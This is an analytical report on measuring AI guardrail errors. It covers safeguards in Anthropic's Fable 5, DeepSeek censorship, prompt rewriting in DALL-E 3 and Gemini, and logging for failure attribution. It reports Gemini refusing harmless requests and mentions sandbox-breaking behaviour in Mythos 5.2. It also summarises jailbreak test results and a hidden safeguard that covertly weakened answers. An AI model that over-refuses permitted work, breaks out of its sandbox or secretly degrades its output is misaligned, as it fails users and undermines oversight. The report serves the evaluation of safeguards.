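Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. It later explained that waiting for a more precise biology classifier, instead of starting with one that blocked almost everything, would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke.

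The August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. The company expected this to help mainly people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and health professionals with clinical questions. Fable 5 still routed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Because the 85% is an average over all biology questions, a working virologist may have noticed no change. The refusals of virus work that LatchBio recorded in September are consistent with that.

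Anthropic would not count most of those refusals as errors. It defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope, and the scope includes "dual-use" research that could help produce either a cure or a weapon. Blocking a legitimate virologist's harmless request for such research is a false positive in the usual sense, but under Anthropic's definition the classifier worked as intended. Evaluators who use different definitions can therefore report very different false positive rates for the same blocked requests, even if they agree on which ones were harmless.

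### Better discrimination or a looser threshold?

A better classifier or a looser threshold could have produced the 85% drop, but a looser threshold also lets more harmful requests through. Changing the imaginary classifier's setting from very strict to strict cuts its false positives by the same 85%, from 199,800 to 29,970, but raises its misses from 15 to 132.

Anthropic's description contains signs of both a looser threshold and a better classifier. Its diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests pass, as it would with a looser threshold. But Anthropic also retrained the classifier and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, and a change of threshold alone would have required neither. Anthropic also considered the requests that the update lets through almost certainly harmless, and had blocked them as a safety margin. The classifier probably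 did improve, but without a miss rate outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from the improvement.

Anthropic could easily check this by giving the old and new classifiers the same harmful and harmless requests and publishing both error rates. If the new classifier caught as many harmful requests and flagged fewer harmless ones, it would be better at telling the two apart, wherever its threshold was set. The area under the curve, the measure from the probation studies, would compare the classifiers across all thresholds at once.

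Later versions of Fable raise the same problem.

| Version | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, August update | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks than at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) |

The figure for Fable 5.1, from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, is a 60% cut in all interventions, right or wrong, not just in false positives. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from early tests in the chat application, Claude Code and Cowork, reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If nearly all blocks concerned one of the two subjects, the overall fall of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks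 were for cybersecurity.

The reductions also compound. If Fable 5.1 kept the August biology classifier, Fable 5.2 makes about 9% as many biology fallbacks as the launch version (0.15 × 0.60). For users who saw the full 60% reduction in Fable 5.1, cybersecurity blocks are down to about 16% of their original level. These are large changes for five months. Anthropic makes the relevant claim, that the latest safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but Pogorelec reports no miss rate to support it.

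Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the cybersecurity classifier added for the relaunch blocks the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known method of attack, so it is little evidence of how often the classifier stops harmful requests in general.

### Constitutional Classifiers

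Anthropic has published more about its weapons classifiers, which it calls *Constitutional Classifiers* because developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and use a language model to generate training examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of error. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. On ordinary traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

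Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor system in shadow mode, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That is about 500 flags per million exchanges, compared with 3,800 additional refusals per million in the older system. The comparison is rough because the models, the months and the things counted all differ. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of an almost eightfold gap, and the two-stage design is a plausible reason for it.

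The detection rate is less certain than the refusal rate because a language model wrote the attacks in the 2025 test, and real attackers learn from failed attempts. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on these safeguards that they may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt.

### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a different kind of classifier, in which the model that held a conversation also assesses it (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little computation because the conversation is already in the model's working memory and the assessment adds only a few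 words of output. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes errors. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. Self-assessment catches about 62 of those 80 and could catch any number of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because a correct flag on one of those 20 would count as a false alarm. This matters in practice, since self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't found.

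A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that across models of four sizes, the detection rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again with 1% false positives. When the developers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell. The training used another model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a teacher. If the stronger classifier in the main test resembles that teacher, some of the 78% may reflect similarities between the two models, including mistakes they both make.

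A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking. It is at least 20 times the rate of the newer Constitutional Classifiers, and if one in 1,000 requests were harmful, about 93% of the flags would be false. Anthropic instead uses self-assessment to find accounts that deserve attention. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. It has found one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

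Grouping flags in this way greatly reduces the base-rate problem. If an innocent user has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is only 0.1%. Someone who has 20 harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of detection, will almost certainly reach three. In practice false flags are not independent, because a crime novelist or a security teacher will trigger them repeatedly. A human reviewer has to recognise such users.

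### Choosing a threshold from stated costs

The total cost of a guardrail's errors is

cost = false positives × cost of a false positive + misses × cost of a miss.

A developer who states how much worse a miss is than a false positive can calculate the weighted total of both errors at each threshold and pick the threshold with the lowest total. For the imaginary classifier and its million requests, the best of the four thresholds depends on the weight given to a miss. The last column uses one false positive as its unit.

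| A miss is worse by a factor of | Best setting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Very loose | 6,400 |
| 100 | Loose | 35,000 |
| 1,000 | Strict | 162,000 |
| 10,000 | Very strict | 350,000 |

If a miss were no worse than a false positive, the developer would do better to switch this guardrail off. That would result in 1,000 misses, which is fewer than the 1,535 errors at the very loose setting.

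The harm from a missed request depends on how much the answer adds to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. With a weaker model, the answer might add nothing beyond a textbook, so a strict filter would be harder to justify. The damage from many cyberattacks can also be repaired, while a pandemic is much harder to undo. And defenders need the same skills as attackers, so false positives in cybersecurity hinder legitimate work. These differences are a good reason for a stricter threshold in biology than in cybersecurity, but they don't determine what either threshold should be. For ordinary products, Artificial Analysis suggests a restrictive guardrail for clinical tools and child safety, and a permissive one for social platforms and creative writing, where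 a few misses are tolerable.

The harm from false positives also varies. When a flagged biology question falls back to Opus 5, the user still gets an answer that is nearly as good for most purposes. An agent with no fallback may lose hours of work. So the same request can justify a strict threshold in one product and a looser one in another. A better fallback model is also a reason to make the filter stricter, because each false positive then does less harm.

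The best filter setting depends on the base rate of harmful requests, even when the harm from each type of error stays the same. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, which makes the strict setting best for the general public in the example. If harmful requests were 100 times rarer among vetted users, the very loose setting would be best for them. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences follow this logic by giving approved professionals access with fewer restrictions. Vetting is useful only if it screens out dangerous applicants, because an attacker who gets through will face the weaker filter.

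## What changes when a layer rewrites instead of blocking?

An evaluator can count the refusals when a guardrail wrongly blocks requests, but a layer that wrongly rewrites a request can leave no refusal to count. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and a layer meant to prevent personal medical advice changes the question to "What does ibuprofen do?" The model gives a clear, accurate and harmless answer. The user may not notice that the answer never mentions combining the drugs, and a grader who sees only the answer may give it full marks.

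Rewriting a request also makes it harder to get a baseline. The model never answered the original question, so an evaluator has to send it again with the layer switched off. Requests blocked by an input filter also have to be sent again, but the evaluator can tell from the refusals which ones they are. Outsiders usually can't tell which requests a layer has rewritten.

### Rewritten requests

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 is a rare case where researchers have measured the effect of rewriting. When a program sends it a description of a picture, GPT-4 by default rewrites the description first, typically adding detail. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to one of three systems: the older DALL-E 2, which used their words unchanged, DALL-E 3 with the usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden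 instruction to leave their words alone. Participants did not know that a system might change what they wrote.

Each of the 1,893 people in the final sample saw a target image and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The same description produces a different image each time, so the researchers generated ten images per description and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that converts images with similar content into similar lists of numbers.

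| System | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, rewriting mostly suppressed | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, usual rewriting | 0.0069 |

Rewriting therefore reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. The paper gives a 95% interval of 40% to 76% for this reduction. That interval may be too narrow, since the remaining gain was only just distinguishable from zero (p = 0.042). The effects are also small, as the full gain is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers read the rewritten descriptions and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

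The true loss on this task was probably somewhat larger, because the hidden instruction didn't prevent all rewriting in the comparison group. But copying an exact image is an unfavourable test for a rewriter, because someone who just wants a nice picture of a harbour may be glad of the detail it adds.

Rewriting may also make it harder for people to learn. Jahani and colleagues ran descriptions that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, without the usual rewriting. This produced only about half of the 0.0164 gain. The other half came from people writing better descriptions once they saw what the newer model could do. When GPT-4 changes a user's description, the picture is based on the changed version, so it gives the user poor feedback on what they wrote. To separate this effect from the direct damage, evaluators could take the original descriptions from people whose descriptions were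 rewritten and run them on DALL-E 3 unchanged.

### The Gemini images

In February 2024 Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini chatbot. Users had found that it depicted historical figures, including the US Founding Fathers, as people of colour (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

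"Tuning" could mean a change to the model's weights or to the instructions around it. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* points to the instructions. It says that Gemini added its own interpretation to each request and passed the result to a separate image model, Imagen 2, which drew the pictures. If that is right, Imagen 2 may have accurately followed the requests it received. Google could check by giving Imagen 2 the users' own words, but outsiders who saw only the pictures could not tell which component caused the problem.

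The failure also shows how a badly chosen test set can make a harmful rewrite look successful. On requests such as "someone walking a dog", a layer that adds variety does what Google wanted. If an evaluator tests only requests like that, the layer will score better the more strongly it intervenes. The test set also needs requests that the layer should leave alone. Here the errors were easy to spot because many people know what the Founding Fathers looked like. A similar error about a less familiar subject could go unnoticed for much longer.

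### Answers that disappear after the model writes them

The Chinese company DeepSeek runs a chat service and also lets anyone download its models. Chinese law requires AI services to restrict politically sensitive content. A downloaded copy runs without the company's filters, so it gives evaluators a baseline that most commercial systems lack.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found another baseline in the data sent by the hosted service. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the 240 versions five times. They recorded both the data that reached their computer and the text shown on the screen. In some cases the service had sent a nearly complete answer and then replaced it with an error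 message. Asked who leads China, Alibaba's Qwen sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user ended up seeing a warning about inappropriate content.

DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. Of its 230 blocks, 143 came after the answer had begun, affecting 70 versions. (One sentence in the paper describes these 143 as blocks on the question, but its percentages show that they were blocks on the answer.) A single run would have caught only about 29 of those 70 versions on average (143 blocks ÷ 5 runs). Blocks on the question were much more consistent across runs, presumably because the question stays the same while the model words its answer differently each time.

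Some services showed no error. Baidu's chatbot sent the whole answer but sometimes displayed only the first word or two. ByteDance's Doubao ended some answers with an apology that looked like part of the model's own reply, although a separate pop-up suggested changing the subject. An evaluator who saved only the on-screen text might conclude that these models write badly or refuse on their own.

#### What the downloaded weights do without the filter

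The recorded data include what the hosted model wrote before the filter acted, but training may already have shaped that text. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied this in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which still censors answers when people run it on their own machines. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors but three American models do not treat as unsafe. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases, and openly refused in 2.7%, so searching the answers for refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship. The researchers chose only prompts that R1 censors, so the results don't measure how often it censors political questions in general.

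A downloaded model is a fair baseline only if it has the same weights as the hosted one. Fortune (2025) compared the online R1 with a version small enough to run on a laptop and found that the small one would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But the small version is a different model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing open model on R1's answers. When Naseh and colleagues gave their prompts to six such models, each censored 0.3% of them or less. The difference Fortune found could therefore come entirely from the weights, so we can learn little from it about the online filter.

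Even DeepSeek's own full-size models differ in how much they censor. The general-purpose model V3, which Naseh and colleagues ran on Microsoft's cloud, censored 13.4% of the prompts that R1 censored. Ablove's team tested a hosted version of V3, but with different questions and with web search on, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the filter's effect. Measuring it would require the same questions, model version and settings in both places.

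US government testers also found a political slant in DeepSeek's downloaded weights. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the later model V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models. The testers ran the weights themselves, so DeepSeek's online filter can't explain the difference. *Six misconceptions about large language models (2026)* concludes that R1's censorship is part of the weights but isn't permanent, since outside groups have edited much of it out.

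#### When there is no clean copy to compare

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tried to build a baseline from the hosted service alone. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere. For 12 topics, the service blocked the request or returned nothing. For another 72, R1's visible reasoning included key words from the topic, but its answer included none. If those answers were censored, counting only blocked or empty responses would have missed 72 of the 84 cases.

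An answer can discuss a topic in different words, so some of the 72 may have an innocent explanation. None of 20 neutral topics showed the pattern, but if it also affected 11% of neutral topics, a sample of 20 would still contain no examples about one time in ten.

The team also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. This is a clever substitute for a base output, but V3 also leaves things out, which would hide some of R1's omissions. V3 may also phrase things differently from R1, and those ordinary differences would look like censorship.

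Models can restrict answers differently in different languages. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that in Chinese the models shifted from refusing political requests towards deflecting them. Comparing refusal rates could therefore make a model seem more open in Chinese when it is only being evasive.

The route used to reach a model can affect whether a question gets answered. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension? (2026)*, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports when the researchers used its maker's own service. It answered all 20 when an intermediary passed them to the same company's servers. The main trigger for refusals by Chinese models was the name of a Chinese political leader somewhere in the report. Using an intermediary doesn't always avoid the filter, though.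 *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* describes errors from Qwen3 Max, accessed through the intermediary OpenRouter, that suggest a filter stopped the questions before they reached the model.

### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

DeepSeek's filter often leaves an error message, and people can download the model's weights to see what the filter removed. Neither check was available for the safeguard that Anthropic announced for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was to weaken the model's help with frontier AI development through hidden prompt changes, steering vectors or fine-tuning, without switching to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original system card, which gives examples of the targeted work: systems for training a model from scratch, software that spreads training over many computers, and the design of AI chips.

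Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. It hid the safeguard because it expected a hidden one to be harder to probe and to cause fewer false positives. There would presumably be fewer false positives because a filter that is harder to probe can be narrower. If people can see each block, they can reword a request until it gets through, so a visible filter needs a wide margin around the forbidden subject.

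Ready, who runs a small travel app, makes the critics' case from a customer's point of view. Ready trained the app's AI components, and many ordinary software companies now do similar work. If Claude gives bad advice about such a component, the developer can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution or a hidden restriction affected the answer. Ready also argues that what counts as "frontier" research keeps changing, since techniques once used only in AI laboratories end up in ordinary products.

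Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic doesn't show how much it would affect users who train models. If one user in a thousand trains models and these users send an average number of requests, 0.03% of all traffic could be 30% of their requests.

A secret safeguard would also have been harder for ordinary customers to detect than for rival laboratories. Suppose the safeguard lowers the success rate on training code from 80% to 60%. A laboratory that runs about 80 affected tasks and 80 equally difficult unaffected ones has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A developer with one bad answer cannot detect the drop. Secrecy would still have slowed a laboratory down, because the laboratory would need another large test for each new wording it tried.

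The hidden safeguard would have been worse for outside evaluators than fallback. They can score fallback answers separately, but they couldn't have told which answers the hidden steering had deliberately weakened, so they would have recorded those answers as the best the model can do.

Anthropic switched to visible fallback within two days, which let users see when it restricted this work. The change did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict the work at all.

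### A test for rewrites

The evaluator first saves the text from before and after the change. For a rewritten request, that means the user's words and the words the model received. The evaluator then sends each version to the same model several times, because answers vary, and in the same period, because providers update their models. For an edited answer, the evaluator needs the full text before editing and the text the user saw.

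In an imaginary test, a layer rewrites 300 requests. The next step is to score separately whether each answer addresses what the user asked, whether it is accurate, and whether it is harmful. The first score has to be based on the user's original request.

| Answers to the 300 requests | Original wording | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Address the user's question | 285 | 240 |
| Are accurate | 255 | 270 |
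| Do both | 245 | 220 |
| Are harmful | 12 | 3 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, and nine fewer answers are harmful. But the share of users who get an accurate answer to their own question falls from 82% to 73%, because the model is answering easier questions than the ones they asked. Whether avoiding nine harmful answers justifies that loss depends on how serious they were, and a single quality score would not show this tradeoff.

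People should judge meaning and harm without knowing which answer came from the rewritten request. The evaluator shows them the user's original request with both answers in random order and asks which answer serves that request better, allowing ties. Suppose raters compare 200 pairs. They prefer the answer to the original request in 90 and the answer to the rewritten request in 50, and they call 60 a tie. Rewriting then wins 36% of the comparisons that aren't ties, with a 95% interval of 28% to 44%, so the preference for the original is unlikely to be due to chance.

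Raters may still favour the longer or more polished answer, which is often the rewritten one. To limit this, they can list what the request requires before seeing either answer, then check each answer against the list. The evaluator should also include pairs where both answers come from the original wording. If raters often find a change of meaning in these pairs, they are reacting to the model's normal variation.

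Evaluators should report results separately for requests that needed rewriting and requests that didn't, because an overall average will hide a failure like Gemini's. Testing on saved requests also doesn't show how people adapt to rewriting. To measure that, evaluators have to randomly assign real users to a system with or without rewriting, as Jahani and colleagues did.

Steering vectors and fine-tuning leave the request unchanged, so there may be no rewritten text to save. The provider has to run the same tasks with the change switched on and off, preferably ones a computer can mark. The tasks should cover unrelated abilities as well as the one the provider means to weaken, since Anthropic's early prototypes also damaged the model's reasoning. Outsiders can't run this test unless the provider lets them turn the change on and off. At best they can compare the model's work on restricted subjects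 with its work on similar unrestricted ones, but part of any gap may exist because the model is better at some subjects than others.

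## What must be recorded so that credit and blame can be assigned?

A company that keeps only the conversation on the user's screen can't test for rewriting or work out later whether a bad answer came from the model, a filter, a fallback or a rewrite. To trace an answer, an evaluator needs a record with these fields.

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The request as typed and as the model received it | Did a layer change the question? |
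| Base output, where one exists | Would the model alone have been right? |
| Each layer's decision and score | Which layer acted, and was it a close call? |
| The rule, its version and its threshold | Would the current system do the same? |
| Reason for the override | Which kinds of override help? |
| The model that answered | Whose ability does the answer reflect? |
| Delivered output | What did the user get? |
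| Later outcome | Was the override right? |

When an input filter blocks a prompt, there is no base output to save. If the company generates one later for testing, it should label the text with the date and model version, since the text is only a sample of what the model might have written.

The record should also include layers that took no action and show whether each one ran. If one filter blocks a request, the next filter never receives it. An evaluator who doesn't know that the later filter never ran may assume it allowed the request, and blame it for a miss it had no chance to prevent.

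Some software for simple prediction models already records several of these fields. Dataiku's *Prediction Overrides*, the documentation for a data-analysis product, describes a record with the original prediction, its probabilities and a flag that is true only if the final prediction differs from the original. The flag is false when a rule applied but changed nothing.

### Tracing one bad answer

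Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a login page still accepts expired passwords, and the answer recommends changing the wrong setting. According to the record, one layer rewrote the request to remove the company's name. A cybersecurity filter then scored it 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, and a weaker model wrote the answer, which no layer edited.

The mistake could have come from the rewrite, the switch of model or chance, so the evaluator runs both versions of the request 20 times on each model and counts the correct answers.

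| | Request as typed | Request as rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| **Main model** | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| **Weaker model** | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The switch made a large difference and the rewrite almost none. Without the switch, the programmer would have had about an 85% chance of a right answer (17 of 20). If the main model had also failed on the request as typed, the model would be at fault, and the switch would have changed little. If it had succeeded on the request as typed but failed on the rewritten one, the rewrite would be the cause.

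The record can show what caused the bad answer, but assigning blame also requires knowing what each layer was supposed to do. If the filter's policy allows ordinary debugging, the filter made an error, and the score of 0.83 suggests that a slightly higher threshold would have avoided it. If the policy blocks every question about login security, the filter worked as intended, and the people who wrote the policy are responsible for the lost answer.

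### Reasons for overrides

A reason code is a short label from a fixed list, such as "promotion" or "recent trend", that a person attaches to an override. It lets an analyst score each kind of override separately. Suppose people override 200 sales forecasts because of a promotion and 300 because of a recent trend. The promotion forecasts improve by 6 percentage points on average, and the trend forecasts get worse by 3. Scoring by reason code shows that the company should keep the promotion overrides and stop the trend overrides, whereas the average over all 500, a gain of 0.6 points, would suggest keeping both.

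People should record the reason for a change before anyone knows the outcome, because explanations are easy to find afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin noticed that forecasters had a ready explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones.

Fildes and Goodwin also surveyed 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, and 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for each adjustment. Yet none of the four British companies they observed did so effectively. If 69% of companies kept good records, the chance that four chosen at random would all fail to would be less than 1%. The four weren't a random sample, and "effectively" sets a higher standard than the survey question did, but the gap suggests that many companies overrate their records. Fildes and Goodwin recommend a review after each large error, as part of a programme to improve forecasts rather than to find someone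 to blame. People who expect blame have a motive to pick the code that is easiest to defend.

Codes can also be wrong for innocent reasons, as when federal probation officers recorded many policy overrides as discretionary.

### What bank regulators ask for

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to set aside for losses, and their staff often change the results. The OCC (2011), a US bank regulator, told banks to document these overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how well they performed, in guidance the Federal Reserve also issued as SR 11-7. According to the guidance, any override is a sign that the model has limitations or isn't working as intended. If the override rate is high or overrides consistently improve the results, the model often needs revision or redevelopment.

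If staff keep correcting a model in the same direction and turn out to be right, its developers can probably build the correction in. A high override rate is much weaker evidence that the model can be improved, because the staff may be wrong. At the American car-parts retailer, for example, buyers' frequent vetoes lowered profitability.

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has a stricter rule, which requires a bank to treat a model as unfit for purpose, and to recalibrate or replace it, if users frequently and materially override it. Under that rule, the car-parts retailer would have had to treat its software as unfit, even though the software was better on average than the people who overrode it.

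If a filter often prevents harmful answers, the developer may need to retrain the model to refuse. But Anthropic deliberately leaves dangerous abilities in the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, because vetted customers use those abilities. So frequent, useful blocks in Fable 5 are part of the design.

The US agencies replaced their guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no passage on tracking overrides. It still mentions overlays and adjustments as possible responses when a model stops performing as expected, and recommends that banks document, justify and evaluate the changes they make to customise a vendor's model.

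The new guidance is also narrower and weaker. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI and fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it covers neither a bank's chatbot nor the keyword filter in front of it. The agencies have committed to issuing a request for information about generative and agentic AI in banking, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026).

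Britain has kept more detailed expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. They cover "post-model adjustments", a term that includes overrides. If a model predicts loan losses of £100 million and managers add £20 million because they fear a recession, the £20 million is a post-model adjustment.

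A bank should report the result with and without the adjustment, so decision-makers would see both £100 million and £120 million. It should record why it made the adjustment and when it will reduce or remove it, and have someone independent review the adjustment. If the same adjustment keeps recurring, the bank should consider whether the model's design is flawed. An amendment in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) did not change any of this.

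Two other parts of SS1/23 would suit AI guardrails well, although the authority wrote them for banks. Firms that deliberately make their estimates cautious should justify and document the caution. Firms should also consider applying the relevant controls to complex fixed rules that strongly affect business decisions, even if those rules don't count as models.

Banks may not keep such records in practice. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* says that when banks make adjustments in stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, they rarely document the reason for the adjustment, who approved it and what would trigger its removal. Grant Thornton sells advice on this, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but Fildes and Goodwin saw a similar problem in forecasting.

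### How Fable 5 reports refusals and fallbacks

Anthropic's apps show a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who use the programming interface, or API, get more detail but have to know where to find it. The API returns a refusal as a normal, successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to monitor the difference between the two counts.

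These are the main fields in the response.

| Field | What it records | What it can leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | The value "refusal" if the request was declined | Whether a classifier or the model declined |
| `category` | The policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio" | Can be empty |
| `model` | The model that produced the returned message | Which models declined first |
| `fallback` block | The point where one model's output gives way to another's | Later turns that go straight to the substitute |
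| `usage.iterations` | Every attempt, with its token counts | The text of a discarded attempt |

The refusal category should be recorded because, according to Anthropic's billing guide, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both appear as "refusal". A named category shows that the refusal came from a classifier, but the source is unclear when the category is empty.

Counting fallback blocks can understate how much of a conversation the substitute handled. For about an hour after a fallback, the API keeps a record of which model answered and may send later turns straight to it. Those turns contain no fallback block, because no model declined them. If a classifier flags the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and the substitute answers everything from then on, there is one fallback block, but the substitute wrote eight of the ten answers. The evaluator therefore has to check `usage.iterations`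 on every turn. The last seven turns also shouldn't count as false positives, since no classifier flagged them.

The record also depends on whether the developer streams the answer. With streaming, the text arrives as the model writes it. If a classifier interrupts, the substitute model continues from the partial text, so the delivered answer contains text from both models. The first event in the stream has already named the original model, so a program that reads only that event will credit the whole answer to Fable 5. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the substitute starts again. The discarded tokens still appear in the usage record, but their text, which is the closest thing to a base output, is lost.

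*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have attributed all of them to Fable 5. To separate the two models' work, testers had to search the logs for switches and match each one to a task.

Anthropic's documented fields don't include the classifier's score, threshold or version. An outsider can therefore learn that the cybersecurity classifier stopped a request, but not whether the score was near the threshold. Without the version, testers have to save the date of every run and compare it with Anthropic's announced safeguard changes. The invisible safeguard would have left users nothing to log.

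### Can another model find the cause?

Even a complete log may be too long for a person to read. Systems in which several AI agents share a task can produce dozens of messages before they fail, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether a language model can read the log and identify which agent caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 such systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

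Those logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that for at least 21% of the failures, even a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. They recorded 220 new failures with each agent's full input, output and tool use, along with the system's configuration, then removed some of these fields to see how much they mattered. They also tried rerunning the system from suspicious steps.

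| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration, no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Everything, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The inputs made the largest difference, which is good evidence for logging the request a model actually received. The reruns helped only a little. The judge also knew the correct answer to the task in these tests. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full log fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

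Naming the right agent can be partly luck. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on one part of the 2025 dataset, a judge using GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of cases and the right step in 6.90%. It often picked the right agent for the wrong reason, which is little help in fixing the system.

A high step score doesn't necessarily show that a method can find the cause of a failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67–96% of the time on their data. Most of the failed agents had given up, and the convention in such cases is to label the step where the agent stopped. Reruns could confirm a decisive error in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), and on those the last-step rule did barely better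 than chance. Most of the other failures may have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that reads nothing. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on some datasets.

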